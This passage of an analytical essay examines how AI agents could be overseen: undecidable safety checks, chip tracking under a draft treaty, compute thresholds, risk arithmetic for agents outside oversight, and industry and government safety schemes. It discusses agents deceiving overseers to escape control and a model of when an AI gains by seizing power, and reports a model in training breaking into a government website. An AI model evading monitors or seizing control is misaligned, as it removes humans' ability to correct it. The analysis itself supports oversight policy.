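which means that it admits everything it must and nothing unsafe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this whenever some set *A* between *O* and *P* has a membership test that a computer can always complete. It doesn't need to recognise every safe program. Some existing software works this way. The eBPF verifier, which guards the core of an operating system, admits only the extension programs it can prove safe. Under another scheme, proof-carrying code, the author has to supply the proof with the program.

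The gatekeeper will always turn away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable rulebook *n* bits long excludes some safe program of about the same length, however large *n* is. He also measured the loss on very small model machines, using the crude rule of admitting only machines containing no forbidden operation. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. These percentages don't carry over to AI agents, which are very different from five-state machines. But an overseer that required proof of safety would probably turn away a great deal of useful work as agents grew more complicated.

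Another way out is to limit how long programs can run. If every program must stop after, say, a million steps, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for that long and watch what it does. But in the worst case, a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this. Pérez-Acle tested seven quicker gatekeepers, each against a program written to defeat it, and all seven failed every time. Ordinary programs were far easier to check. Among 2.2 million random ones, tests of 128 steps or more blocked every program known to be unsafe. The theorem is therefore mostly a problem when someone tries to deceive the overseer, as a superintelligent agent that wanted to escape oversight might.

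Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building AI systems from parts with proven properties and forcing them to stop after a fixed number of steps. A filter then checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This makes the system slower and sometimes less accurate. Agents run an AI model in a loop, which may never end even if each pass does, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that eventually forces the whole agent into a final state.

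A filter of this kind is limited by its definition of harm. It can stop an agent from ordering a listed pathogen, but it may not detect that an innocent-looking purchase is one step in a harmful plan. Pérez-Acle's proofs have the same limit because they cover a specified forbidden operation, not harm in general. For an overseer, defining harm may well be harder than getting round the theorem.

Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, said that the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable", according to the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. This goes further than the paper, which allows that an approximate checker might have a very small error rate, though never zero. An overseer that refuses doubtful programs can err mostly by blocking safe ones. But it can refuse only the programs submitted to it, so it never checks an agent running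 on a computer it hasn't detected.

### Why an overseer would count chips

Finding an agent by looking for its software is very hard, because anyone with access to a model can copy it in minutes and the copy looks like any other large file. The chips that train and run advanced AI are much easier to find. They are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. A site with that many chips needs a large building, cooling and a lot of electricity.

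The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors, in only a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three companies, two Korean and one American, dominate the market for the memory. China is trying to copy every stage, but MIRI considers its progress slow. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies worked together, no other country could realistically make the most advanced chips.

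An overseer that controlled the chip supply chain could count new chips at the factory and track them to their buyers. If it also checked how the buyers used them, it could catch outsiders who rented chips over the internet. Chips sold before the counting began would be harder to trace, but they wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider who couldn't get new ones would have fewer working chips each year.

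Counting chips shows where agents could run. To learn what the agents are doing, the overseer also has to inspect the work on each chip, and a data centre may run thousands of agents for different customers at once. An inspector with a list of every large data centre would know which machines to switch off in an emergency, but might not know which customer's agent had caused it.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

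In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with a detailed plan for using compute to control AI. A shorter version later appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while still allowing people to use existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

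The draft sets limits on training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Some developers have already exceeded the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Members could change the limits later.

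A separate rule would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, sixteen chips would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. The owner of a small cluster could therefore secretly carry out a training run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

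Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police track down existing chips rather than rely on owners to declare them, since some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some. They would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and open sources such as satellite images. They would need to physically locate the chips because remote checks are still immature, and an owner could defeat some of them by not installing a software update. Waiting until new chips outnumbered the old ones would not be enough, because ten thousand hidden chips can train the same model whatever their share of the world's supply.

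At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to show whether the owner was training a new AI or running an existing one. These would let the coalition allow more uses with fewer visits.

The agreement would come into force in stages, as arms control agreements often have. States would begin by sharing information and building confidence, then develop ways to verify compliance, and take on stricter commitments as political support grew. This would make the agreement easier to start, but the early stages would cover very little. A government that joined at the first stage might have several years to hide chips before inspectors could look for them.

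Even if fully implemented, the agreement would cover less than a universal overseer has to. It is mainly meant to stop people from *training* more capable AI, and it would let them keep running the models they already have. Sixteen H100s are far too few to train a leading model from scratch, but they can run many copies of a smaller one. Scher and colleagues say that if someone had already trained an AI that was dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. They want a halt before that happens, partly to avoid needing those measures.

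### How quickly a chip limit wears out

A limit on chips loses its force as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose that training some dangerous AI takes 2,000 chips today, and that an overseer therefore monitors every cluster of 2,000 or more. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, the number of chips needed after *t* years is

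2,000 / *kᵗ*.

With a threefold fall each year, 2,000 chips become about 74 after three years. With a sixfold fall, they become about 9.

| Years | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,333 | 667 | 333 |
| 2 | 889 | 222 | 56 |
| 3 | 593 | 74 | 9 |
| 4 | 395 | 25 | 2 |
| Time until 16 chips are enough | 11.9 years | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |

The last row uses a limit as low as the draft's. An overseer that monitored every cluster of more than 16 chips from the start would catch this project for about four years at the threefold rate, but for less than three years at the sixfold rate. The calculation assumes the same type of chip and the same length of training. Training for twice as long would take about half as many chips, so the limit would have to be even lower to catch such a project.

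Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 estimate of past progress in language models. The sixfold rate is an assumption, but progress could plausibly speed up, because AI systems may take over more of the research and a single invention can bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, or roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady progress because the coalition might get little warning. Progress could also slow down, and the limit would then last longer than shown in the table.

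Chip wear would not offset gains in efficiency. An agent outside oversight would have to lose two-thirds of its working chips every year to cancel a threefold annual gain.

The coalition could lower its limits as methods improved. According to MIRI, the coalition's technical body could do so immediately when delay would be dangerous, and the change would last 30 days unless the coalition's council objected. But every reduction brings more people under inspection. A limit of 2,000 chips affects large companies and governments, while a limit of nine affects university departments and small firms. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous if methods kept improving for long enough, and they are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers.

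They therefore propose restricting the research that makes training cheaper, which would let the coalition monitor fewer computers but require it to monitor more people. In the example above, if restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to one and a half, the 16-chip limit would last about 12 years instead of 4.4. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so investigators could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only approved methods. MIRI also proposes that coalition members arrest people who move abroad to continue banned work.

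Restrictions would slow the research only where governments enforced them. MIRI accepts that scientists in countries outside the coalition could go on reducing the number of chips needed. It expects that a country with little compute would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage this way, partly because researchers need chips to test their ideas. This estimate seems reasonable for a small, poor country, but less so for a large one that already has chips and researchers.

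### Whether control of one input would be enough

If developing AI requires compute, models and researchers, an overseer could stop people from developing it outside its reach by denying them any one of the three. This would work only if the overseer controlled that input almost completely and outsiders continued to need it.

Models are the hardest of the three to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no later agreement can recall every copy. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are public. A government can forbid new releases, but an outsider with enough chips and knowledge can still train its own model.

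Human researchers can't be copied, and at present there are few enough of them to keep track of. But they can move, work in secret or publish ideas that others use. If AI comes to do most AI research, an outsider may not need human researchers. The outsider would then need a great many chips to run AI researchers, so control of compute would matter even more, at least until the AI researchers found methods that used fewer chips.

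Compute is the best input to control for now because chips are physical objects that a few companies make and inspectors can count. However, the amount of compute needed to build a capable agent falls as software improves. An outsider might also build its own chips, perhaps with robots in a hidden factory, though this would probably take much longer than improving the software. Controlling chips alone can therefore work, but probably for years rather than permanently. Restricting research would extend that period, though the overseer would then be controlling two inputs.

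### Which agents could be covered, and for how long

The easiest agents to oversee are those that run in large data centres for law-abiding companies. Governments know where most of these companies are and could require them to keep records, admit inspectors and install a way to shut agents down. This would require little surveillance of the general public. It could last for as long as the companies prefer large data centres to smaller ones, which may be a long time because large sites usually cost less per task.

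Current law falls far short of overseeing every agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, the most influential AI law in force. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its detailed duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as the administration of justice, and many agents are not used in these ways. The EU has also postponed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who check systems periodically are poorly equipped to oversee agents that keep acting between checks, or to step in when something goes wrong. Responsibility is also often split, because one company may supply the model, another build the agent and a third use it.

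A coalition that included the main chip-making countries could probably also cover most attempts to train new leading models. It would have to track chips, inspect all but the smallest clusters and question researchers. How long this coverage lasted would depend on how good training methods were at the start and how fast they improved. In the worked example it would last about three to twelve years, but nobody knows how many chips a dangerous AI would need. Secret state projects are the most doubtful case, because a government can use its police and intelligence services to hide a site from inspectors.

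None of these measures can reach agents that run on small private machines. Many of these agents use models that are already public, and most are probably harmless. If any became able to cause a catastrophe, the overseer would have to either inspect private computers, which would create opportunities for abuse, or leave those agents out of reach. Scher and colleagues would restrict scientific research to achieve a halt, but they regard monitoring people's own computers as morally undesirable even if it worked.

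## What follows when some agents stay outside

An overseer will probably not reach every secret state project and every agent on a private machine, so plans should assume that some agents will stay outside. The danger depends on how the harm grows with the number and strength of those agents. The next three cases illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers and are not forecasts.

### When one outsider is enough

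Suppose an overseer covers 99.9 per cent of a million AI agents, leaving 1,000 outside. Suppose also that supervised agents never cause a catastrophe, and that each outsider has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 63 per cent, as in the earlier example of a thousand holders of a dangerous technology.

| Coverage | Outsiders | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
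|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | over 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 1% | 10% |

Raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent barely reduces the risk here, because a catastrophe is nearly certain either way. The risk falls substantially only with the last fractions of a per cent, and even they mostly delay a catastrophe. At 99.99 per cent coverage, the risk over a decade is as high as the risk over a single year at 99.9 per cent.

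The calculation assumes that the outsiders are independent, so one agent's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. Real outsiders might run copies of the same published model and share its flaws. If all 1,000 always failed together, the yearly risk would be only 0.1 per cent, but when they did fail, all 1,000 would act at once. Such correlation lowers the risk if one agent is enough to cause the worst harm, and raises it if the harm takes many agents acting together. Uncertainty about the agents has a similar effect. If each outsider's yearly chance of failing is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent, and is the same for all of them, the yearly risk is about 43 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

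### When outsiders need a minimum share

Outsiders could do some kinds of harm only if they were strong. To overpower everyone else's defences, for example, they might need a large part of the world's compute. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of all resources and double them every nine months, while supervised agents double theirs every twelve. The ratio of outsiders' resources to everyone else's then doubles every three years. Starting from 1 to 99, it must double about 6.6 times to reach parity, which takes about 20 years. If the outsiders double their resources every six months instead, the ratio doubles every year and they reach parity in under seven years.

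| Outsiders' share of all resources | Years if they double every nine months | Years if they double every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 15.1 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 19.9 | 6.6 |

Better coverage at the start only delays parity. If the outsiders began with 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, parity would come about ten years later in the slower case and a little over three years later in the faster one. Slowing their growth to the same pace as everyone else's would prevent it. An overseer in this situation should therefore be more concerned with how fast the outsiders grow than with how many there are.

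The longer times in the table are hard to take literally, since doubling every nine months for 20 years would multiply the outsiders' resources by more than a hundred million. It is also unclear whether outsiders would grow faster than members. They would save the time and money that members spend on audits, but they might struggle to buy chips or find customers.

### When harm is proportional

Suppose that each unsupervised agent causes $10,000 of fraud a year and can do nothing worse. With a million agents in the world, each extra percentage point of coverage brings 10,000 more under supervision and prevents $100 million of fraud a year. The gain is the same whether coverage rises from 50 to 51 per cent or from 98 to 99.

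An overseer could then stop extending its coverage once going further would do more harm than it prevented, as police forces do with ordinary crime. It would have no reason to search private homes for the last few agents. But the same overseer may face all three kinds of harm at once, and it may not know which kind a new capability will bring until someone has used it.

### Who leaves first, and what happens to those who stay

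The outsiders are unlikely to be a random sample of agents, although the discussion so far has treated them as one. Inspection takes some of an honest company's time and money, but it could ruin a company with a secret weapons project. Agents with the most to hide, or the most to gain from breaking the rules, have the strongest reason to leave or never join.

Which agents stay outside can matter more than how many do. Suppose that the overseer covers 99.9 per cent of the million agents, leaving 1,000 outside, and that only 1,000 of the million are dangerous, each with the same 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the outsiders are a random 1,000 agents, only about one of them will be dangerous, and the yearly risk from outsiders is about 0.1 per cent. If the outsiders are exactly the dangerous agents, the risk is 63 per cent.

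In practice, the agents who stay outside are never exactly the dangerous ones. Some people stay outside because they value their privacy or distrust the overseer, and many small developers never reach the size at which the rules apply. Some dangerous actors prefer to join, because membership brings benefits and a good reputation. Even so, the number of agents an overseer covers is, on its own, weak evidence of how safe the world is.

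Outsiders also put pressure on the members to relax their safety rules. In the second case above, suppose these rules are the reason the members need twelve months to double their resources instead of nine. If they relaxed the rules, they could double in nine months and the outsiders would never catch up. But the supervised agents would then be less safe, and there are far more of them than outsiders. If looser rules gave each of the 999,000 supervised agents in the first case a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, they would add as much risk as the 1,000 outsiders do.

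Members may also relax the rules to keep a wavering member from leaving. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader resists such pressure and keeps to its pause while a rival races if it fears losing control enough. A company whose investors expect it to stay ahead may not fear losing control enough to keep pausing.

### The conjecture that every advanced agent must prefer peace

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better to seize power than to cooperate. He starts with one AI and one human authority. The AI earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and at each step there is a probability *p* that people switch it off for good. It can instead seize control, which costs *C* once and removes the threat. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI cares about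 the future. Its incentive to seize power is

Δ = [*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*] − 1/[1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)].

The first bracket is what the AI expects from a takeover, and the last term is what it expects from cooperating. Suppose *γ* is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown at each step is 1 per cent. If the AI loses *C* = 1 by carrying out a takeover, Δ ≈ 48 and it gains by rebelling. If *C* = 50, Δ is about −1 and cooperation is slightly better. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which *C* is enormous, because harming people goes against its goals.

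He then argues that peace between the two sides can be stable only if Δ is negative. If the AI would lose nothing by rebelling, the authority expects a rebellion and tries to shut the AI down first, and the AI has no reason to wait. He conjectures that with many AIs, peace probably requires Δ to be negative for every advanced agent, because one that gains from a takeover could start a conflict that draws in the rest. He adds that human groups could make things worse, for instance by promising an AI rewards for its loyalty.

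If the conjecture is right, partial exit among advanced agents is always unstable, and 99.9 per cent coverage is not much better than 90 per cent. But Saklakov does not prove it, and he leaves the mathematics of many agents to future work. He also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so his argument applies only to agents strong enough to win. A weak outsider with the same ambitions would be a much smaller problem. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, attacks can fail, and a larger number of rivals makes peace more likely.

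Saklakov's formula also suggests that pursuing an outsider without being able to stop it may be worse than leaving it alone. At *γ* = 0.99, a takeover has to cost more than about 49 to deter an AI that faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. If the overseer's pursuit raises that chance to 5 per cent, the cost has to exceed about 82. The model assumes that a takeover brings safety but no extra resources, so an AI that nobody can switch off has no reason to seize power, even at zero cost. In practice, an outsider that wanted everyone else's data centres would have a reason to attack even if it felt perfectly safe.

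### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The leading American AI companies have already faced, on a small scale, the problem of some developers staying outside shared oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 to test the most advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokerage firms under government supervision. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and openly available models but exempt start-ups and academic systems.

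Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea, but without the government. They plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It does not appear to have launched by early December. The Authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said how it would enforce the standards. The founders are still debating whether it should test models itself or leave that to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026).

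The three companies had wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body. 李 reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta thinks each company should answer for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body over them all, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta and Nvidia also argue that the Authority would protect the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors, Infobae reports.

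This last objection is serious because the founders would help decide which models count as "frontier" and what tests they must pass. A test that costs Google very little could ruin a small rival. But Meta and Nvidia have interests of their own, since Meta would have to meet standards that its competitors wrote, and Nvidia sells chips to small developers as well as large ones.

李 reports that the founders do not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Developers outside the evaluations do not necessarily have something to hide, but their absence still matters because once a developer publishes a model, no standards body can recall the copies.

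### The White House accord

Meta and Nvidia were willing to sign a weaker agreement. On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information's report on the Authority, they joined Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

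The accord is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, the head of the chip company AMD, the founder of Amazon and two executives of the data company Palantir attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two signatories could therefore pass very different audits.

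The government has since added some deadlines. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December officials met the six companies. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group (Folha de Pernambuco, *EUA*, 2026). In July, xAI had been the only major laboratory outside the Forum.

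The accord has brought in Meta and Nvidia, which the Authority has so far failed to do, but it requires much less of them. Voluntary schemes commonly attract more companies when their obligations are weaker. A company that fell behind its rivals could also leave the accord with little consequence beyond embarrassment.

Three bills in Congress would change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence for every release of an advanced model. SAFE, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. None has passed, and most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Infobae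 reports that the Super Intelligence Force has ruled out promoting new legislation.

### Closing markets to outsiders

A government with no authority over a foreign company's laboratories can still put pressure on the company by refusing to let it sell to the government's citizens. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced mandatory safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. Under the plan described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and companies that broke them would face significant penalties. The government has not published a draft law or said how advanced a model must be for the rules to apply.

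Australia had a particular reason to act because an OpenAI model in training broke into a government health website in June. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. A reporting duty would at least have made the delay unlawful.

One medium-sized country may not have enough customers to change a large company's behaviour. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr therefore suggest that "middle powers" such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union open their combined markets only to companies that test their models before release and accept independent audits. In *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), Aguirre goes further and asks every country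 to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

A company will accept such conditions if access to the market is worth more to it than the cost of complying. If it earns $10 billion a year in the participating countries and compliance costs $2 billion, it has a strong reason to comply. Exclusion hurts a company that refuses by leaving it less money for chips. In the second case above, if exclusion lengthened the outsiders' doubling time from nine months to twelve, they would never catch up with the members.

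The method works poorly on outsiders who do not need customers. An army can develop agents with public money, and a criminal group may not care whether its software is legal. People can download an open model even if its developer is barred from selling it to them. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth more to it than all existing markets combined may also decide that it can do without the Australian market. China is an obvious gap in Hassabis's plan, and TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to submit their models. The United States might not join an international effort either. According to Aguirre, Trump in September rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

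Governments can also cut outsiders off from chips, cloud services and payment systems. This affects even some outsiders who have no customers, since almost everyone still needs hardware. But chips can still reach outsiders despite the restrictions. Hashim and colleagues report that in December members of Congress questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that he said he had not known about it. If a chipmaker cannot always tell where its own products end up, an overseer will have trouble tracking them too.

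### Deterrence and force

An outsider that does not need customers may still fear punishment if it has something to lose and the overseer can tell who is responsible for an attack. A company has assets to lose and a state has territory, but an agent with copies in several countries may lose little when somebody shuts one down. Herd worries more about identifying the attacker, because someone who can hide an attack, or make it look like another's work, could set two rivals against each other.

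One of Herd's readers imagined a world of about a hundred AIs in which none held more than a fifth of the total power. Any one might be able to destroy everything, but the others would stop it. The AIs would know one another's strength so well that the weaker side would give way without a fight. Herd doubts such a balance would last more than a few years, because each owner would at least prepare weapons in case someone else did. He thinks peace is easier to keep with fewer owners, which is a reason to keep the number of strong outsiders small even if it cannot be zero.

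The overseer could also destroy an outsider's data centre, sabotage its software or seize its chips. Apart from the question of whether it may force anyone to join, using force has practical problems. Force is easiest to use early on, while the outsider is weak, but that is also when there is the least evidence against the outsider. In the second case above, outsiders who double their resources every nine months need about ten years to grow from 1 per cent to 10 per cent of the world's resources. A government that waited for proof would face a much stronger opponent, but acting sooner might mean attacking a harmless project.

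Force is most useful against an outsider of moderate strength whose location is known, such as a company with a large data centre in a country that refuses to act. Using force against a nuclear-armed state could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, and an agent on a private machine cannot be targeted if no one knows where the machine is.

### Making outsiders less dangerous

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would rather protect people from attacks than control everyone who might launch one. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls "d/acc". His examples include better ventilation, early detection of new diseases, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He dislikes solutions that put one group in charge of everyone's safety, because that group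 could itself become a threat.

If better defences in the first case above cut each outsider's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the risk from 1,000 outsiders falls from 63 per cent to about 10. The overseer would have to find 900 of them to reduce the risk as much. These defences don't depend on knowing who the outsiders are, and they also protect people against supervised agents that go wrong and against the overseer itself. In the second case, defences raise the share of resources an attacker needs. If that share rises from 10 to 25 per cent, the world gains almost five years against outsiders who double every nine months, but only a year and a half against those who double every six.

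Herd replies to proposals of this kind that physics favours the attacker. It is much easier to blow something up than to build something that survives the explosion, and he sees no reason why AI would change that. Drones with ordinary explosives are enough to show this, and an AI that invents new weapons would worsen the imbalance. He admits that some of his other examples are close to science fiction and says he hopes he is wrong.

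He is probably right about explosives, but his argument is weaker for other threats. A software flaw disappears once everyone installs the repair, and clean air protects a building's occupants even against pathogens that nobody has designed yet. These defences have to be ready before an attack, though, and refitting the world's buildings would take many years, while a new pathogen can spread within weeks. Buterin himself does not rely on defence alone. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 per cent or more for a year or two in an emergency, to give defenders time. This would require controlling a great deal of hardware, but not every agent.

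### Outsiders who could never be recalled

The most extreme way to leave is to settle another star. The economist Robin Hanson argues that a world government that wants to remain comprehensive must forbid this, because it could not bring the settlers back. Even the nearest star is more than four light-years away. If settlers there broke the rules, the government would hear of it more than four years later, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. If the settlers' resources doubled every nine months, they could grow more than two-thousandfold in the meantime. The settlers' descendants might eventually return as rivals, with their own technology and values.

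The government would therefore have to stop the first ship before it left, when nobody aboard had done anything wrong. Hanson's argument is about governments in general, but an overseer of AI agents would have the same reason for a ban, since settlers would almost certainly take agents with them. Herd, however, thinks that if several powerful AIs existed, spreading out among the stars might ease the pressure to fight, because building something new would be more attractive than attacking a distant neighbour.

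A comprehensive government could try to avoid the ban by sending an overseer with the settlers. This overseer would have to deal with new problems without waiting eight years for instructions, and the government on Earth could not quickly correct it if it began to follow its own rules.

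## Whether leaving should be possible

A ban on leaving would mean that no agent could lawfully escape supervision, but it would also give the overseer less reason to treat its members well. A company can leave a voluntary scheme that leaks its secrets or favours its competitors, and the scheme then loses the company's fees and cooperation.

### Exit and voice

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, the people who belong to it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He applied the distinction to customers of firms, members of associations and citizens of states. A customer can switch brands without persuading anyone, while a citizen who wants a better police force has to write letters, vote or organise a protest.

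Being able to leave and being able to complain can each strengthen the other. Suppose an overseer's staff read a member company's confidential designs, and the company complains. The overseer's director has more reason to investigate quickly if the company can withdraw than if it has to stay.

But exit can weaken voice, because the members who notice a decline first and mind it most are often the first to go. Hirschman gave the example of state schools. When they get worse, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the state schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. The pupils who remain may be worse off than if nobody had been able to leave. Hirschman also observed that some Latin American rulers encouraged their opponents to go into exile, where they could oppose them less effectively.

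An overseer's most alert members would probably be those with enough technical staff to check its work. Suppose nine states belong to it, a majority can dismiss the director, and five want him gone because they have found evidence of abuse. If two of the five leave, they escape the abuse, but only three of the remaining seven favour dismissal, so the director stays. Hirschman thought loyalty could help, since members who feel attached to an organisation stay longer and try to repair it.

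### How large a group exit can protect

A member's threat to leave works only if the overseer would be worse off without that member. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this with agents that may join groups, each led by a self-interested centre. Each group has a fixed cost *κ* per round, which its *m* members, including the centre, share equally. For an overseer, this could be monitoring software that costs the same however many agents it watches. An ordinary member also loses *ℓ* per round because it gives up control of its own decisions.

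An agent on its own pays *κ*, and a well-treated member of a group bears *κ*/*m* + *ℓ*. Joining is therefore worthwhile if

*m* ≥ *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *κ* at 1 and *ℓ* at 0.6, so *m* must be at least 2.5 and the smallest attractive group has three members. The ordinary member would bear 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 in a group of two, which is more than it would bear alone, and about 0.93 in a group of three.

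The centre can exploit a member by taking *d* from it in each round. The member can't leave until the end of a binding period of *L* rounds. After each round the whole interaction continues with probability *δ*, and otherwise it ends for good. When the binding period is over, the victim detects the exploitation and leaves with probability *α*, and nobody takes its place. The centre's expected gain from exploiting one member for one binding period is

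*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*).

If the victim leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1). The difference is *κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)], and the centre pays it in every later round. Its expected loss is therefore

*αδ*ᴸ*κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − *δ*)].

The centre has no reason to exploit the member if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ/[*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)].

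With *d* = 0.4, *δ* = 0.99, *L* = 5 and certain exit (*α* = 1), the right-hand side is about 48.5. The left-hand side is 7 × 6 = 42 for a group of seven and 8 × 7 = 56 for a group of eight, so seven is the largest size at which the threat of exit is enough to deter the centre from exploiting a member. In a group of seven, the centre gains about 1.96 from exploiting one member and loses about 2.26. In a group of eight, it gains the same amount but loses only 1.70.

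Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call a group accountable when the centre does better by treating its members well. Everyone in a larger group has a lower cost, but the centre also has less to lose when a member goes. Losing one member raises the centre's cost per round from 0.33 to 0.50 in a group of three, but only from 0.033 to 0.034 in a group of 30.

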